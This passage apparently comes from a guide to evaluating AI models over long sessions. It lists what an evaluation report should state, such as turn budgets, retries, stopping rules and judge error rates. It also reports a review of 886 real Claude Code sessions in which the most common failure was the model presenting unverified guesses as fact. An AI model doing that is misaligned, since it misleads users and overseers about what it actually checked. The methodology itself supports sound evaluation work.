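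After release, the company can check the forecast against a random sample of real sessions. *Frontier Model Safety Is Moving to Runtime* describes such a review, in which Anthropic examined 886 real Claude Code sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The most common problem was presenting unverified guesses as fact (41 cases).

### What a report should state

- The turn or step budget, what counts as a turn or step, and whether any sessions started partway through, with the source of their histories.
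- How many retries and restarts the test allowed, how many replies the model produced in abandoned attempts, and how many times the developer ran the whole test.
- The stopping rule, including whether sessions continued after a first failure and what else could end them.
- The number of sessions still at risk at each turn, or at regular intervals. In the plan above, this would be 450 at the first step, about 360 at step 400 and 338 at step 500.
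- The uncertainty in the cumulative failure probability, with the judge's rates of missed failures and false alarms at early and late steps.
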